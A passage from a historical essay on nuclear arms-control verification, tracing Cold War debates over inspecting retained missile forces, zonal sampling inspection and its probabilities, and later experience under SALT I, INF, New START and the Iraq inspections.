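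Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, gave a rough estimate of how many nuclear warheads inspectors might miss. It appeared in his article on comprehensive agreements in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. By then both powers had large stocks of nuclear material, and inspectors would have to work out past production from physical evidence. According to Wiesner, the result could be wrong by 50 to 500 large weapons. He thought further study could greatly reduce the uncertainty, but with the methods of the time a country could have appeared to declare and destroy its whole stockpile while keeping enough weapons to wreck another country.

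Khrushchev answered that bombs are useless without something to carry them. Wiesner partly agreed. He wrote that with very good control over missiles and aircraft, one could accept less adequate control over warheads, and vice versa. He expected negotiators to settle for some uncertainty about each and to rely on the overlap. But very good control over missiles would include knowing that nobody had hidden any, so inspectors would still have to search, though for carriers, which are larger and harder to hide than warheads.

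The timetable of the Soviet draft treaty made this worse. States would have destroyed their last missiles and bombers by the fifteenth month, but inspectors would not have been free to go anywhere until the programme ended after forty-two months. For those twenty-seven months, a state that had kept some missiles would have been the only one with any, and inspectors would have been largely confined to factories and places where disarmament was under way. Wiesner, writing about the 1959 version, said leaving adequate inspection until after very extensive disarmament was clearly unacceptable to the West. But he didn't dismiss the plan as propaganda, and he believed the two sides could agree on inspection if they first agreed on the goal.

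By the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union itself had dropped its proposal to abolish all missiles in the first stage. Finkelstein notes an amendment that would let each of the two powers keep a strictly limited number on its own territory until the end of the second stage. The amendment brought back a ceiling on missiles, and so the need to count them.

The two governments had disagreed from the beginning about whether abolition or inspection should come first. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that their first important argument over disarmament was about how controls would relate to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, not about how much inspection there should be. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it wanted an international body to own or manage every dangerous atomic plant before it gave them up. The Soviet plan that year would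 have required states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, with controls to follow.

### More inspection as the weapons become fewer

Wiesner gave inspectors two jobs. They would first verify each state's disclosures by confirming that the listed weapons were where the state said they were and that the list was complete. They would then search for secret production and hidden weapons for as long as the agreement lasted. How sure they needed to be depended on what the treaty allowed. They could accept more doubt about a small hidden force under a treaty that left both sides with large missile forces than under one that outlawed missiles altogether.

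His reason was that a protected missile force is hard to destroy. In Wiesner's *Daedalus* article, each side keeps 200 missiles in underground concrete shelters. An attacker whose missiles land within a mile of the target half the time would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of destroying at least 190 of the 200. A cheat would therefore have to build a force several times the legal size, and limited inspection would be enough to detect that. Wiesner warned that such calculations depend heavily on the accuracy figure, which is hard to obtain and changes as missiles improve.

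An undeclared stock that inspectors could safely miss at the start of disarmament could decide a war towards the end. In his example, an attacker needs five missiles for each target. With a ceiling of 200, an attacker that hid another 200 would have 400 missiles, far short of the 1,000 needed. With a ceiling of 20, it would need only about 100, and its 200 hidden missiles would be more than enough.

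Wiesner concluded that negotiators could size missile forces to fit whatever inspection they could agree on, and that better inspection would make smaller forces safe. He suggested starting with modest inspection and perhaps 200 to 500 missiles on each side, then reducing the number as confidence in the inspectors grew. Because states might have hidden weapons, he felt strongly that both sides should keep a small nuclear force until that confidence was considerable.

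He also pointed out that inspectors need not find every hidden missile. They need only a good chance of finding one or a few if there are many. Suppose a state hides each missile in a separate place, and each has a 2 per cent chance of discovery in a year. The chance that inspectors find at least one of 200 is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. For ten missiles it is only 18 per cent. A fairly light search can therefore rule out a large secret force long before it can rule out a small one, which fits a plan that begins with high ceilings. The figures are only illustrative, and they depend on the missiles being in separate places. If all 200 are in one tunnel, the chance of finding any of them is 2 per cent.

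This supports McCloy's principle, but it weakens the case for thorough inspection of retained forces from the first day. Finkelstein saw this difficulty in the first stage of the American plan. If a violation in any one year could put the other side at a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent, governments could begin with inspectors who looked only for large violations and leave more intrusive inspection until later. One might even say that demanding more inspection than a measure required invaded another country's sovereignty for no good reason.

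The outline set out the principle that inspectors would verify agreed levels throughout, but it tied the extent of inspection at each stage to the amount of disarmament and the risk from a violation. It also suggested opening each country to inspection one zone at a time.

Finkelstein had several doubts about postponing heavy inspection. Nothing in the record since 1945 showed that Moscow would accept light inspection any more readily. The designers of a light system would also have to guess how much cheating was harmless, and new weapons could make the guess wrong. Leaving an inspection power unused is easier than getting every government to agree to a new one. Inspection also had to satisfy legislators as well as generals. When the Senate's preparedness subcommittee opened the hearings at which Foster appeared, its chairman, John Stennis, asked whether technology could yet provide "rigid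 and foolproof enforcement" of a treaty.

*Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), which began as contract work for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, states flatly that no inspection system can be perfect. It proposes judging a system by whether it adequately protects the parties' interests, which is much closer to Wiesner's test than to the senator's.

### The targets

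None of this answers the Soviet objection that an inspector's list is also a target list. The Americans did answer the general charge of spying. In March 1962 Rusk told the Geneva conference that inspectors would see little of the country under the Western plan for a nuclear test ban. Soviet observers would accompany them in Soviet vehicles to places where instruments had recorded a suspicious tremor, and in a year they could inspect at most one part in 2,000 of the country. Finkelstein found the speech very convincing. But it was about earthquakes and test explosions, and he acknowledged that inspectors checking a ceiling on missiles would have to go to the launch sites.

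His own reply was that secrecy was losing its value. Missiles that could survive an attack or move around would depend less on it, and American U-2 flights had already revealed much about Soviet forces and factories. Reconnaissance satellites were probably revealing more. The same reasoning applies to Wiesner's 200 missiles, because the concrete protects them even when the enemy knows where they are. These expectations were reasonable for the later 1960s, but in 1961 they gave little comfort to a government whose missiles stood on exposed launch pads that the other side was still trying to find. An inspection treaty would have had to operate during the years before the concrete was in place.

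The percentage cuts made the problem harder. If a state has 70 missiles and its enemy has 140, the enemy can aim two at every known site. After both sides cut 30 per cent, they have 49 and 98, and the enemy can still aim two at every known site. The American plan looked fair because it preserved the existing ratio, but this also left the weaker side with the same reason to hide its missiles.

Equal ceilings would have helped more. If each side had only 200 protected missiles, and destroying one took five attacking missiles, neither side could have destroyed more than a fifth of the other's force, even with a complete list of sites. But confirming that neither side had more would have required inspectors to count the missiles and search for hidden ones. A completed count might have made it tolerable for each side to have revealed its sites, but each would have had to reveal them before knowing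 the result.

The dispute involved two substantive disagreements. The first is over what states should promise. Washington wanted them to keep agreed numbers of missiles and bombers for years, while Moscow at first wanted them to give up all of these at once. The second is over whether inspectors can count the weapons a state keeps without showing its enemies where to aim.

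## Attempts to inspect retained forces without exposing them, 1962 to 1964

By the spring of 1962 each government knew what the other would not accept. Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, had proposed a way to count some of a state's retained weapons without giving its enemies a full list of targets. Inspectors would examine one part of a country at a time, and the other side would choose which part.

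Sohn called this the territorial method. The title of his chapter on it, "Phasing of Arms Reduction", implies that he wanted to phase the arms cuts themselves by territory, whereas the Americans phased only inspection that way. Finkelstein credits Sohn with the idea and calls it ingenious. He compares it to how factories and food inspectors judge a batch by testing a few items, but notes that a state can rearrange its weapons to make the sample unrepresentative.

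### How the zones would have worked

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), the published text of the April outline, gives the American version as one example of how inspection could increase as disarmament progressed. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 70 missiles and the treaty calls for 20 zones.

1. The state divides its own territory into 20 zones.
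2. At the start of each yearly step, it declares the total for each zone to the International Disarmament Organization. It might declare four missiles in zone 7, without saying where they are.
3. The other side picks zone 7. Neither the state nor any of its allies has a say in the choice.
4. The state now gives the exact locations of the four missiles. Until the inspectors have finished, nothing may cross the zone's boundary unannounced.
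5. Inspectors visit the four sites, then search the rest of the zone from the air and on the ground for a fifth missile.
6. Zone 7 stays open while inspectors move on to other zones. By the end of the third stage they have been everywhere.

The scheme works because of the order of these steps. The state commits itself to a figure for zone 7 before it knows that anyone will look there, so it cannot correct the figure afterwards. If it declared four missiles and has five, the inspectors have a fair chance of finding the fifth, because they are searching a twentieth of the country instead of all of it. The scheme therefore tests whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate, while the missile sites in the other 19 zones stay secret.

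The secrecy covered only weapons and troops. States would have to declare the location of every weapons factory and test site at the outset, and inspectors could visit these wherever they were. The example does not address missiles at sea. The outline listed the Polaris missiles on American submarines among the weapons to cut, but a submarine on patrol is outside every zone.

The outline left the number of zones and the speed of opening them to negotiation. The same week, Joseph Godber, the British delegate in Geneva, proposed opening 10 per cent of the zones when states had eliminated 10 per cent of their arms, 20 per cent of the zones at 20 per cent, and so on, according to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's 23rd meeting. He thought this respected the Soviet principle that the percentage of inspection must not exceed the percentage of disarmament.

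### The chance of finding a violation

If the other side picks zones at random, the chance that it opens at least one containing undeclared weapons is

**P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)**

N is the number of zones, k the number that contain undeclared weapons, and n the number opened. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that no opened zone contains undeclared weapons, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

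If the other side opens three of the 20 zones, a state that cheats in one zone has a 15 per cent chance of being caught. If it cheats in four, the chance that the first zone opened is clean is 16 in 20. If the earlier zones are clean, the chance is 15 in 19 for the second and 14 in 18 for the third. Multiplying these gives a 49 per cent chance that all three are clean, so the state has about a 51 per cent chance of being caught.

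The next table applies Godber's rule to a state that starts with 70 missiles and spreads them evenly over its zones. The last row shows the end of the second stage of the American plan.

| Cut so far | Zones opened, of 20 | Chance of opening the only cheating zone | Chance of opening at least one of four | Declared missiles left | Of these, in unopened zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
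| 10% | 2 | 10% | 37% | 63 | 57 |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 62% | 56 | 45 |
| 30% | 6 | 30% | 79% | 49 | 34 |
| 65% | 13 | 65% | 99% | 25 | 9 |

For the first three years this looks like a good trade-off. A state that cheats in several places will probably be caught by the end of the first stage, while an honest state still has 34 missiles that an attacker cannot locate from the inspectors' reports. The protection weakens later because cuts and inspection both reduce the number of missiles in unopened zones. Halving the force and opening half the zones leaves only a quarter of the original missiles uninspected.

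The probabilities are correct only if inspectors always find what is hidden in a zone they open. If they open three zones but find what is hidden only half the time, the chance of catching a state that cheats in four zones drops from 51 to 28 per cent, and the chance of catching a state that cheats in one zone drops from 15 to 7.5 per cent.

Clean results from a few zones also give only limited assurance. If inspectors find no cheating in three of 20 zones, the other side can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only cheating in 12 or more zones. After six clean zones, it can rule out cheating in seven or more. So in its first years zonal inspection could have ruled out widespread cheating but not one large hidden stockpile. That might have been tolerable while both sides still had large forces, for the reasons Wiesner gave in 1960.

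### How a state could beat the sample

The formula is based on the number of zones, not the number of weapons. If a state hid 200 missiles in one zone, the chance of discovery with three zones opened would still be 15 per cent. Inspectors would presumably find 200 missiles more easily than five, but only if that zone were among the three opened.

A state hiding weapons would also choose that district with care. The outline did not require a random choice, so the other side could pick zones using the declared totals and its own intelligence. It would probably pick the zones with the most missiles, so the cheating state would hide weapons in a zone where it had declared almost none. Choosing at random prevents this but makes no use of what the other side already knows.

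Finkelstein worried that a government drawing its own zone boundaries would draw them to suit its own security, and that a government choosing which zones to inspect would pursue its own priorities, which might be learning about missile sites more than catching a cheat. A state could respond by spreading its missiles evenly, so that no zone was much more interesting than another, but only if it had enough launch sites. If its whole force stood at five sites, at most five zones would show any missiles, and the other side could use three picks to locate at least three of the sites. The scheme therefore gave the least protection to a small force at a few fixed sites, even though such a force needed protection most.

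Mobile weapons raise a different problem, because a state could drive them out of a zone after it was selected but before anyone was watching the roads. The rule that an inspected zone stays open prevents a state from moving hidden weapons into a zone after the inspectors have finished with it.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists whom Finkelstein quotes, had noticed further problems with any fixed quota of inspections. Once the inspectors have used up their quota for the month or the year, a state can cheat freely until the next period begins. It can also create suspicious evidence somewhere harmless so that the other side uses up its inspections there.

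Finkelstein still thought the zones were a promising step, because inspecting everything at once might be destabilising, or appear to be, and sampling would cost less. He suggested extending the method from territory to factories, army units and depots. Where secrecy mattered little to deterrence, states could declare the exact location of each, and inspectors would visit a selection. The inspectors would also need to sample undeclared places, such as factories that supposedly made no military goods.

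### The Soviet reply

Clemens and Griffiths write that Moscow rejected the scheme as "inspection prior to disarmament", and therefore as espionage. They cite the committee's record for 16 April, two days before the Americans submitted the outline, so the delegates had evidently already heard of the idea.

Godber told Zorin that if he did not like the zones, he was obliged to suggest something else, not just keep declaring that any verification of remaining forces was espionage. Godber saw some hope in Zorin's acceptance of permanent checks on factories that had once made missiles or bombers, and proposed referring the question to a sub-committee.

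Under Godber's rule, the percentage of zones inspected would have equalled the percentage of weapons destroyed. After a 10 per cent cut, inspectors would have watched the destruction of a tenth of the weapons, which the Soviets accepted. They would then have examined every remaining weapon in a tenth of the zones, which the Soviets had refused to allow. The zones limited how much of the retained forces inspectors saw at any one time, but Zorin objected to their seeing any retained forces before disarmament was complete.

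Semyon Tsarapkin, who had taken over from Zorin, gave the main Soviet statement on the zones on 26 November 1962, when the committee returned from a recess of two and a half months. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighty-Third Meeting* (1962) records him saying that the Americans wanted 30 per cent of a state's territory opened in the first stage for "all-round control over the remaining armaments". He said that for the Soviet Union this meant opening an area as large as the whole United States at the very beginning of disarmament.

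He was exaggerating, since 30 per cent of the Soviet Union was about 6.7 million square kilometres and the United States covers more than nine million. The outline gave no percentage, and Godber's rule would have reached 30 per cent only at the end of three years. Zones did not have to be equal in area, so the Soviet Union could have drawn small ones around its bases and large ones across empty Siberia. Even with the right figures, though, the Soviet government, which regarded secrecy as a large part of its defence, would have had to open a great deal of land in return for a 30 per cent cut.

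The Soviet Union had not always objected to opening part of its territory. At a Geneva conference on surprise attack in 1958, it proposed a zone of aerial photography covering eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States, and six ground posts in each country. But Moscow had chosen those areas itself and already knew what they contained, whereas under the American scheme it would have drawn the zones and someone else would have chosen which to inspect.

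Tsarapkin also made the procedural argument that nobody could work out the details of control before agreeing on the disarmament measures to be controlled. He said Western inspection plans were abstractions that everyone would have to discard. His argument was close to Dean's rule that the obligation determines the type of control. By then the Soviet Union had proposed a limit on the number of missiles, and the two men could have agreed on Dean's rule and then asked what sort of control that limit required.

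### Gromyko's retained missiles

At the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1962, Andrei Gromyko proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a small number of missiles beyond the first stage, instead of destroying them all within it. The United Nations circulated a revised Soviet draft treaty with this change on 24 September. Clemens and Griffiths trace the idea of this "nuclear umbrella" to American scientists at a Pugwash conference in Moscow two years earlier. The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss the danger of nuclear war.

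Tsarapkin set out its terms in November:

- Each of the two powers could keep an agreed and "strictly limited" number of intercontinental missiles, anti-missile missiles and anti-aircraft missiles.
- All of them had to be on its own territory.
- They could stay until the end of the second stage, by which time states would have destroyed their nuclear weapons and the missiles would have no further use.
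- Everything else that could deliver a nuclear weapon would still go in the first stage, together with all foreign bases.

He presented this as an answer to Western complaints that the original draft would upset the strategic balance and leave NATO's European members exposed. It was a real concession because the Soviet Union had insisted since 1960 on eliminating every carrier in the first stage.

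The umbrella's value depended on details that Tsarapkin refused to discuss. Western delegates had asked at the General Assembly what kind of missiles the two powers would keep, and where. He replied that there was no point in going "over maps looking for points" until the West had accepted that disarmament should begin by eliminating carriers and foreign bases. He said only that the number of missiles, the most important detail, must be too small for a world-wide nuclear war, because with many missiles the situation would be virtually the same as before.

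That is a sensible reason for a low ceiling, but by Wiesner's reasoning a low ceiling needs the most thorough inspection. The permitted anti-missile missiles made a low ceiling riskier, since even a modest defence might stop the few missiles that survived an attack. Because the retained missiles had to be on national territory, the Americans would also have lost their submarines, the hardest part of their force to find. They would have had to accept all this in principle before learning how many missiles they could keep or how anyone would verify the number.

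Tsarapkin's account of the amendment included no provision for inspectors at the launch sites. The draft of March 1962 allowed inspectors to go anywhere only when disarmament was complete. Unless Moscow changed that provision too, inspectors would have no right to search for extra missiles until the permitted ones were gone.

The Soviet Union later proposed keeping the umbrella until the end of general and complete disarmament, one stage longer than Gromyko had first offered. The Czechoslovak delegate described the proposal in these terms at the 214th meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, in 1964. According to the committee's record, he said its work on general disarmament that year had been almost entirely about delivery vehicles, and this proposal in particular. The extension became part of the draft treaty as an addendum, which the United Nations lists in a later background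 paper. The extension fits awkwardly with what Tsarapkin had said in 1962. If missiles are pointless once the warheads have gone, keeping them through the third stage makes sense only if the two powers also keep some warheads.

It is less clear whether Moscow ever firmly offered to let inspectors count the retained missiles at their launch pads. Such an offer would have fitted Khrushchev's 1961 condition to McCloy that the foreign bases must go first, because the Soviet draft would have closed those bases in the first stage. Inspectors at the pads could have confirmed that the declared missiles were within the limit, but they would have had to search elsewhere for undeclared ones. Inspection by zones was the only proposed method that allowed such searches before the end of disarmament.

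### How far the gap had narrowed

In his November speech Tsarapkin listed the Soviet concessions of the past few months, and it was a respectable list.

| | American outline, April 1962 | Soviet draft, March 1962 | Soviet position, November 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Troops after the first stage | 2.1 million | 1.7 million | 1.9 million |
| First cut in conventional weapons | 30% of major types | In proportion to troop cuts | 30% of all types |
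| Length of the first stage | 3 years | 15 months | 2 years |
| Length of the whole programme | 6 years, plus a third stage still to be agreed | 4 years | 5 years |
| Long-range missiles after the first stage | 70% of the original number | None | A small agreed number |
| Counting retained forces | By zones, from the first stage | Only when disarmament is complete | No change |

The two sides were now close enough to bargain on troops, conventional weapons and timing. They were still far apart on missiles, but both accepted that some should remain after the first stage. Clemens and Griffiths thought this was perhaps the most important change in the Soviet position, and judged the proposals of late 1962 more feasible than those of the spring. They also faulted every comprehensive Soviet plan from late 1956 to late 1962 for refusing to let anyone verify existing weapons.

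The concessions made that refusal more serious. By November the Soviet Union was proposing to keep some missiles for years, so it could no longer say that there would soon be none to count. It had also adopted the American 30 per cent cut in conventional weapons, but applied it to every type. The American outline had limited the cut to major weapons, which are relatively easy to verify. Clemens and Griffiths call the result a "staggering problem" of verification, because the Soviet version would have included light weapons that are easy to hide. Both changes brought the promises in the Soviet plan closer to those in the American one, but they also added promises that inspectors could not check by watching weapons being destroyed.

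The Western side had not solved the problem either. Its best scheme would have protected a large, scattered force for a few years, but the Soviet Union did not yet have such a force, and inspectors could easily have missed a single hiding place. A better scheme would have needed Soviet help with details such as the number of zones, whether to choose them by lot, and how to stop movement between them. The Soviet Union would not discuss the details of inspection until the West accepted the first stage of the Soviet plan, which the West refused to do without knowing how inspection would work.

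The Cuban missile crisis, a month before Tsarapkin spoke, seems to have hardened both positions. Dean concluded that more inspection was needed. He told the same meeting that secret attempts to gain a military advantage were now obvious, and that agreements could not rest on good faith alone. Tsarapkin took the crisis as support for the Soviet terms for the first stage, saying it had shown how urgent it was to close foreign bases. He said the United States had brought the world close to nuclear war over a few launch pads in Cuba while keeping its own missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

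Both governments then put their effort into smaller agreements. The 1963 test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests, whose inspection the two governments had disputed for years. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, judged that the Soviet Union took a growing interest in such specific measures from 1962 until Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, while general disarmament remained a tactic for protecting its standing among communist parties. Wainhouse and colleagues wrote in 1968 that discussion in recent years had been almost entirely about limited agreements.

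They also pointed out that most of these partial measures resembled items in the first stage of the old plans, and that several together might need much the same verification. In January 1964, for example, President Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and bombers. William Foster told the committee that this would require less inspection than general disarmament. But a freeze caps forces without reducing them, so under the Soviet formula of control over disarmament, inspectors would have had nothing to inspect.

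## What later disarmament showed about declared and hidden weapons

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold their launchers for long-range missiles close to existing numbers for five years. This Interim Agreement came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). All of these launchers were retained forces, so McCloy's rule would have required inspectors to visit missile bases in both countries. Neither government admitted inspectors, and each counted the other's launchers using satellites instead.

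### Silos and satellites

National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check another state's compliance. In Article V of the agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to deliberately hide things from them. The Soviet government had shot down an American U-2 twelve years earlier. Now it agreed not to interfere with American spy satellites, even though they were photographing the missile bases that Khrushchev had closed to inspectors.

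The negotiators limited missile silos, which are large, slow to build and fixed in place, so satellites could count them. Neither side could start building new fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The agreement gave no figure for these launchers and the Soviet delegation did not offer one, so the Americans used their own intelligence count as the baseline. Moscow had refused to let anyone verify such a baseline in 1960.

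Satellites could also track reductions. The Soviet Union was allowed more launchers on submarines if it dismantled older ones, and early in 1976 it was about forty behind schedule. Soviet officials admitted this in the joint commission on compliance and agreed to hold back new submarines from sea trials until they had caught up, which they did within months. In 1973 the Americans had noticed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile fields and suspected that they were extra launchers. The Soviet side said they were for launch control, and the Americans took several years to satisfy themselves that this was true.

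Nothing revealed after the Soviet Union broke up suggests that it had hidden any silos. But the agreement was verifiable partly because it left out whatever satellites could not count. It limited neither warheads nor stored missiles. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads they could fire rose steeply while launchers stayed within the agreed limits.

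### Abolishing one class of missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, tested Khrushchev's argument that abolition would leave little to count. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

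With Soviet consent, inspectors did far more than watch the destruction of missiles, which would have been enough if Khrushchev had been right. By July 1987, according to the US Department of Defense, Moscow had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch missiles being eliminated, and allow inspection of missile inventories and facilities. The last of these was close to what Zorin had refused in 1961. It covered missiles that the Soviet Union was due to destroy but would keep for up to three more years.

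Each side listed its missiles, launchers and sites in a memorandum attached to the INF Treaty. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the list against what was there. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* dates these baseline inspections to between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Crews blew up unarmed missiles and burned their stages, or cut missiles in half and severed the wings and tails. Inspectors later returned to confirm that bases had closed, and could visit listed sites at short notice until 2001.

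Inspectors under the INF Treaty also watched factory gates. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to monitor the plant that had made Pershing II missiles. They inspected every departing vehicle long enough to carry a banned missile. The Americans chose to monitor a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had made the SS-20 and was in a district closed to foreigners.

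Votkinsk shows why abolishing one weapon doesn't end the need to inspect others. The plant still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union intended to keep and that had a stage resembling one from the SS-20. The Americans could be sure that a canister did not contain an SS-20 only by examining the SS-25s, so they measured canisters and later X-rayed some of them. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases on request, up to six times a year, and leave the missiles in the open for satellites to photograph.

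The treaty did not cover the warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that either side could adapt them for other weapons. Leaving them out followed Khrushchev's reasoning that bombs matter little without something to carry them, but each side still had plenty of other carriers.

The Soviet list was accurate about the sites the inspectors visited, but it was harder to judge whether the list was complete. Some American intelligence estimates of the number of SS-20s had been well above the Soviet figure, and opponents of the treaty asked where the rest were. No hidden SS-20s were ever found. Supporters of the treaty argued that a secret force would decay because its crews could not train openly or test the missiles in flight.

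In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them before the treaty was signed and had not told the American negotiators. Moscow maintained that the missiles belonged to its allies and so fell outside the treaty. Inspectors working from the Soviet list had no reason to look for them.

The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a new ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* criticised the withdrawal because it removed legal and political pressure on Russia to comply. The alleged violation involved new production, which American intelligence detected years after the inspections had stopped, and not the 2,692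 missiles the two sides had destroyed. Finkelstein had expected total bans to be easier to inspect, but the two governments could not agree on whether this missile was banned.

### Inspecting the missiles that states kept

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, left both countries with large nuclear forces. The INF Treaty served as an example for START I, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but its final limit was zero. START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. New START allowed 700, with no more than 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. Both treaties therefore needed the kind of verification described in the sentence that McCloy withdrew.

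Under New START, each side gave the other a full set of figures twice a year, and a notification whenever it moved a missile between facilities or took one out of service. Every missile had its own identification number. The two sides could each make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. An inspection of deployed missiles went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors flew in at short notice and then named the base they wanted to see. The host had to stop moving treaty weapons in or out of it.
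2. At the base, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile.
3. The inspectors chose one missile.
4. The host opened its front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

As with the zonal inspection of 1962, the host had to commit to a figure before it knew where the inspectors would look. Suppose one missile in five has an extra warhead. The chance that ten random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If the proportion is one in fifty, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A few inspections were therefore enough to deter widespread cheating.

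These inspections did not create the target list Khrushchev had feared. Satellites had already located the silos, and the missiles most likely to survive an attack were on submarines at sea or on vehicles that could leave their bases. Inspectors could count those missiles in port or at a base without learning where they would be in a crisis. As Finkelstein had expected, better-protected forces made inspection safer.

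New START was weaker at checking that declarations were complete. Inspectors could go only to sites the two states had listed, and each side relied on its own intelligence to detect missiles elsewhere. The treaty also set no limit on warheads in storage, so either state could keep thousands without violating it or showing them to anyone.

The inspections ended several years before the treaty did. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, after 328 inspections in nine years. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021 but did not resume inspections. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation the following month, though Moscow said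 it would respect the numerical limits. The United States also stopped sending Russia treaty data that year.

The effect was greatest on warhead counts, because satellites could still show silos and submarines but not how many warheads were inside a missile. In its report on 2024, the State Department said it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit on deployed warheads throughout the year, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

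New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. On the day the six months ran out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not accepted the offer and wanted a better agreement that included China. In July, Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, had reported a Russian ambassador's complaint that the Americans were ready to use their "return potential", meaning the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles and bombers.

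At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reported that Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Their agreement was a statement of intent, and no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic forces or gives either country a right to inspect the other's.

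### Iraq destroys its own evidence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to accept inspectors. The inspectors had far wider powers than anyone had discussed in Geneva, because Iraq had lost the war. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons. It left out its entire biological weapons programme and many missiles and chemical munitions.

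The inspectors' work on the declared weapons went well. By the end of 1998 they had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The difficulty came from weapons they had not seen destroyed. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare. It kept poor records and admitted destroying the missiles only the following March.

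Iraq had reduced its undeclared stock, but it had also lost the best way of proving that it had done so. Inspectors had to work from fragments, interviews and purchase records. This worked well for missiles, which have engines and parts with serial numbers, and inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. They found it much harder to measure liquid poured into the ground years earlier.

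Uncertain wartime records created another problem. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document gave the number as 13,000. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that this left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, enough to hold about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Both totals were uncertain, and even a 5 per cent error in the larger one could make almost 1,000 bombs falsely appear to be missing, or hide a real shortfall of the same size.

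"Unaccounted for" could mean that Iraq had hidden the bombs, used them, destroyed them or never filled them. The American and British governments treated such gaps as strong evidence of existing weapons and invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that production had resumed. Over the following years, soldiers found several thousand old chemical shells and bombs, many of them corroded, but these dated from before 1991 and were not the active arsenal that the two governments had described.

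Others thought Iraq had kept weapons that it had in fact destroyed, which was the opposite of the mistake McCloy worried about. Iraq's earlier lies made this mistake easy to make. It had denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, and admitted making them only in July 1995, after inspectors had traced its large imports of material for growing bacteria. Saddam Hussein also seems to have wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, which gave him a reason not to prove fully that they were gone.

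Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, so there was no way to know the number destroyed, which the remainder formula requires. Having observers watch the destruction would have protected Iraq as well as its enemies.

### Syria's second declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried abroad in 2014 to be destroyed. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) reviews the joint mission that oversaw the work. The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, verifies the convention.

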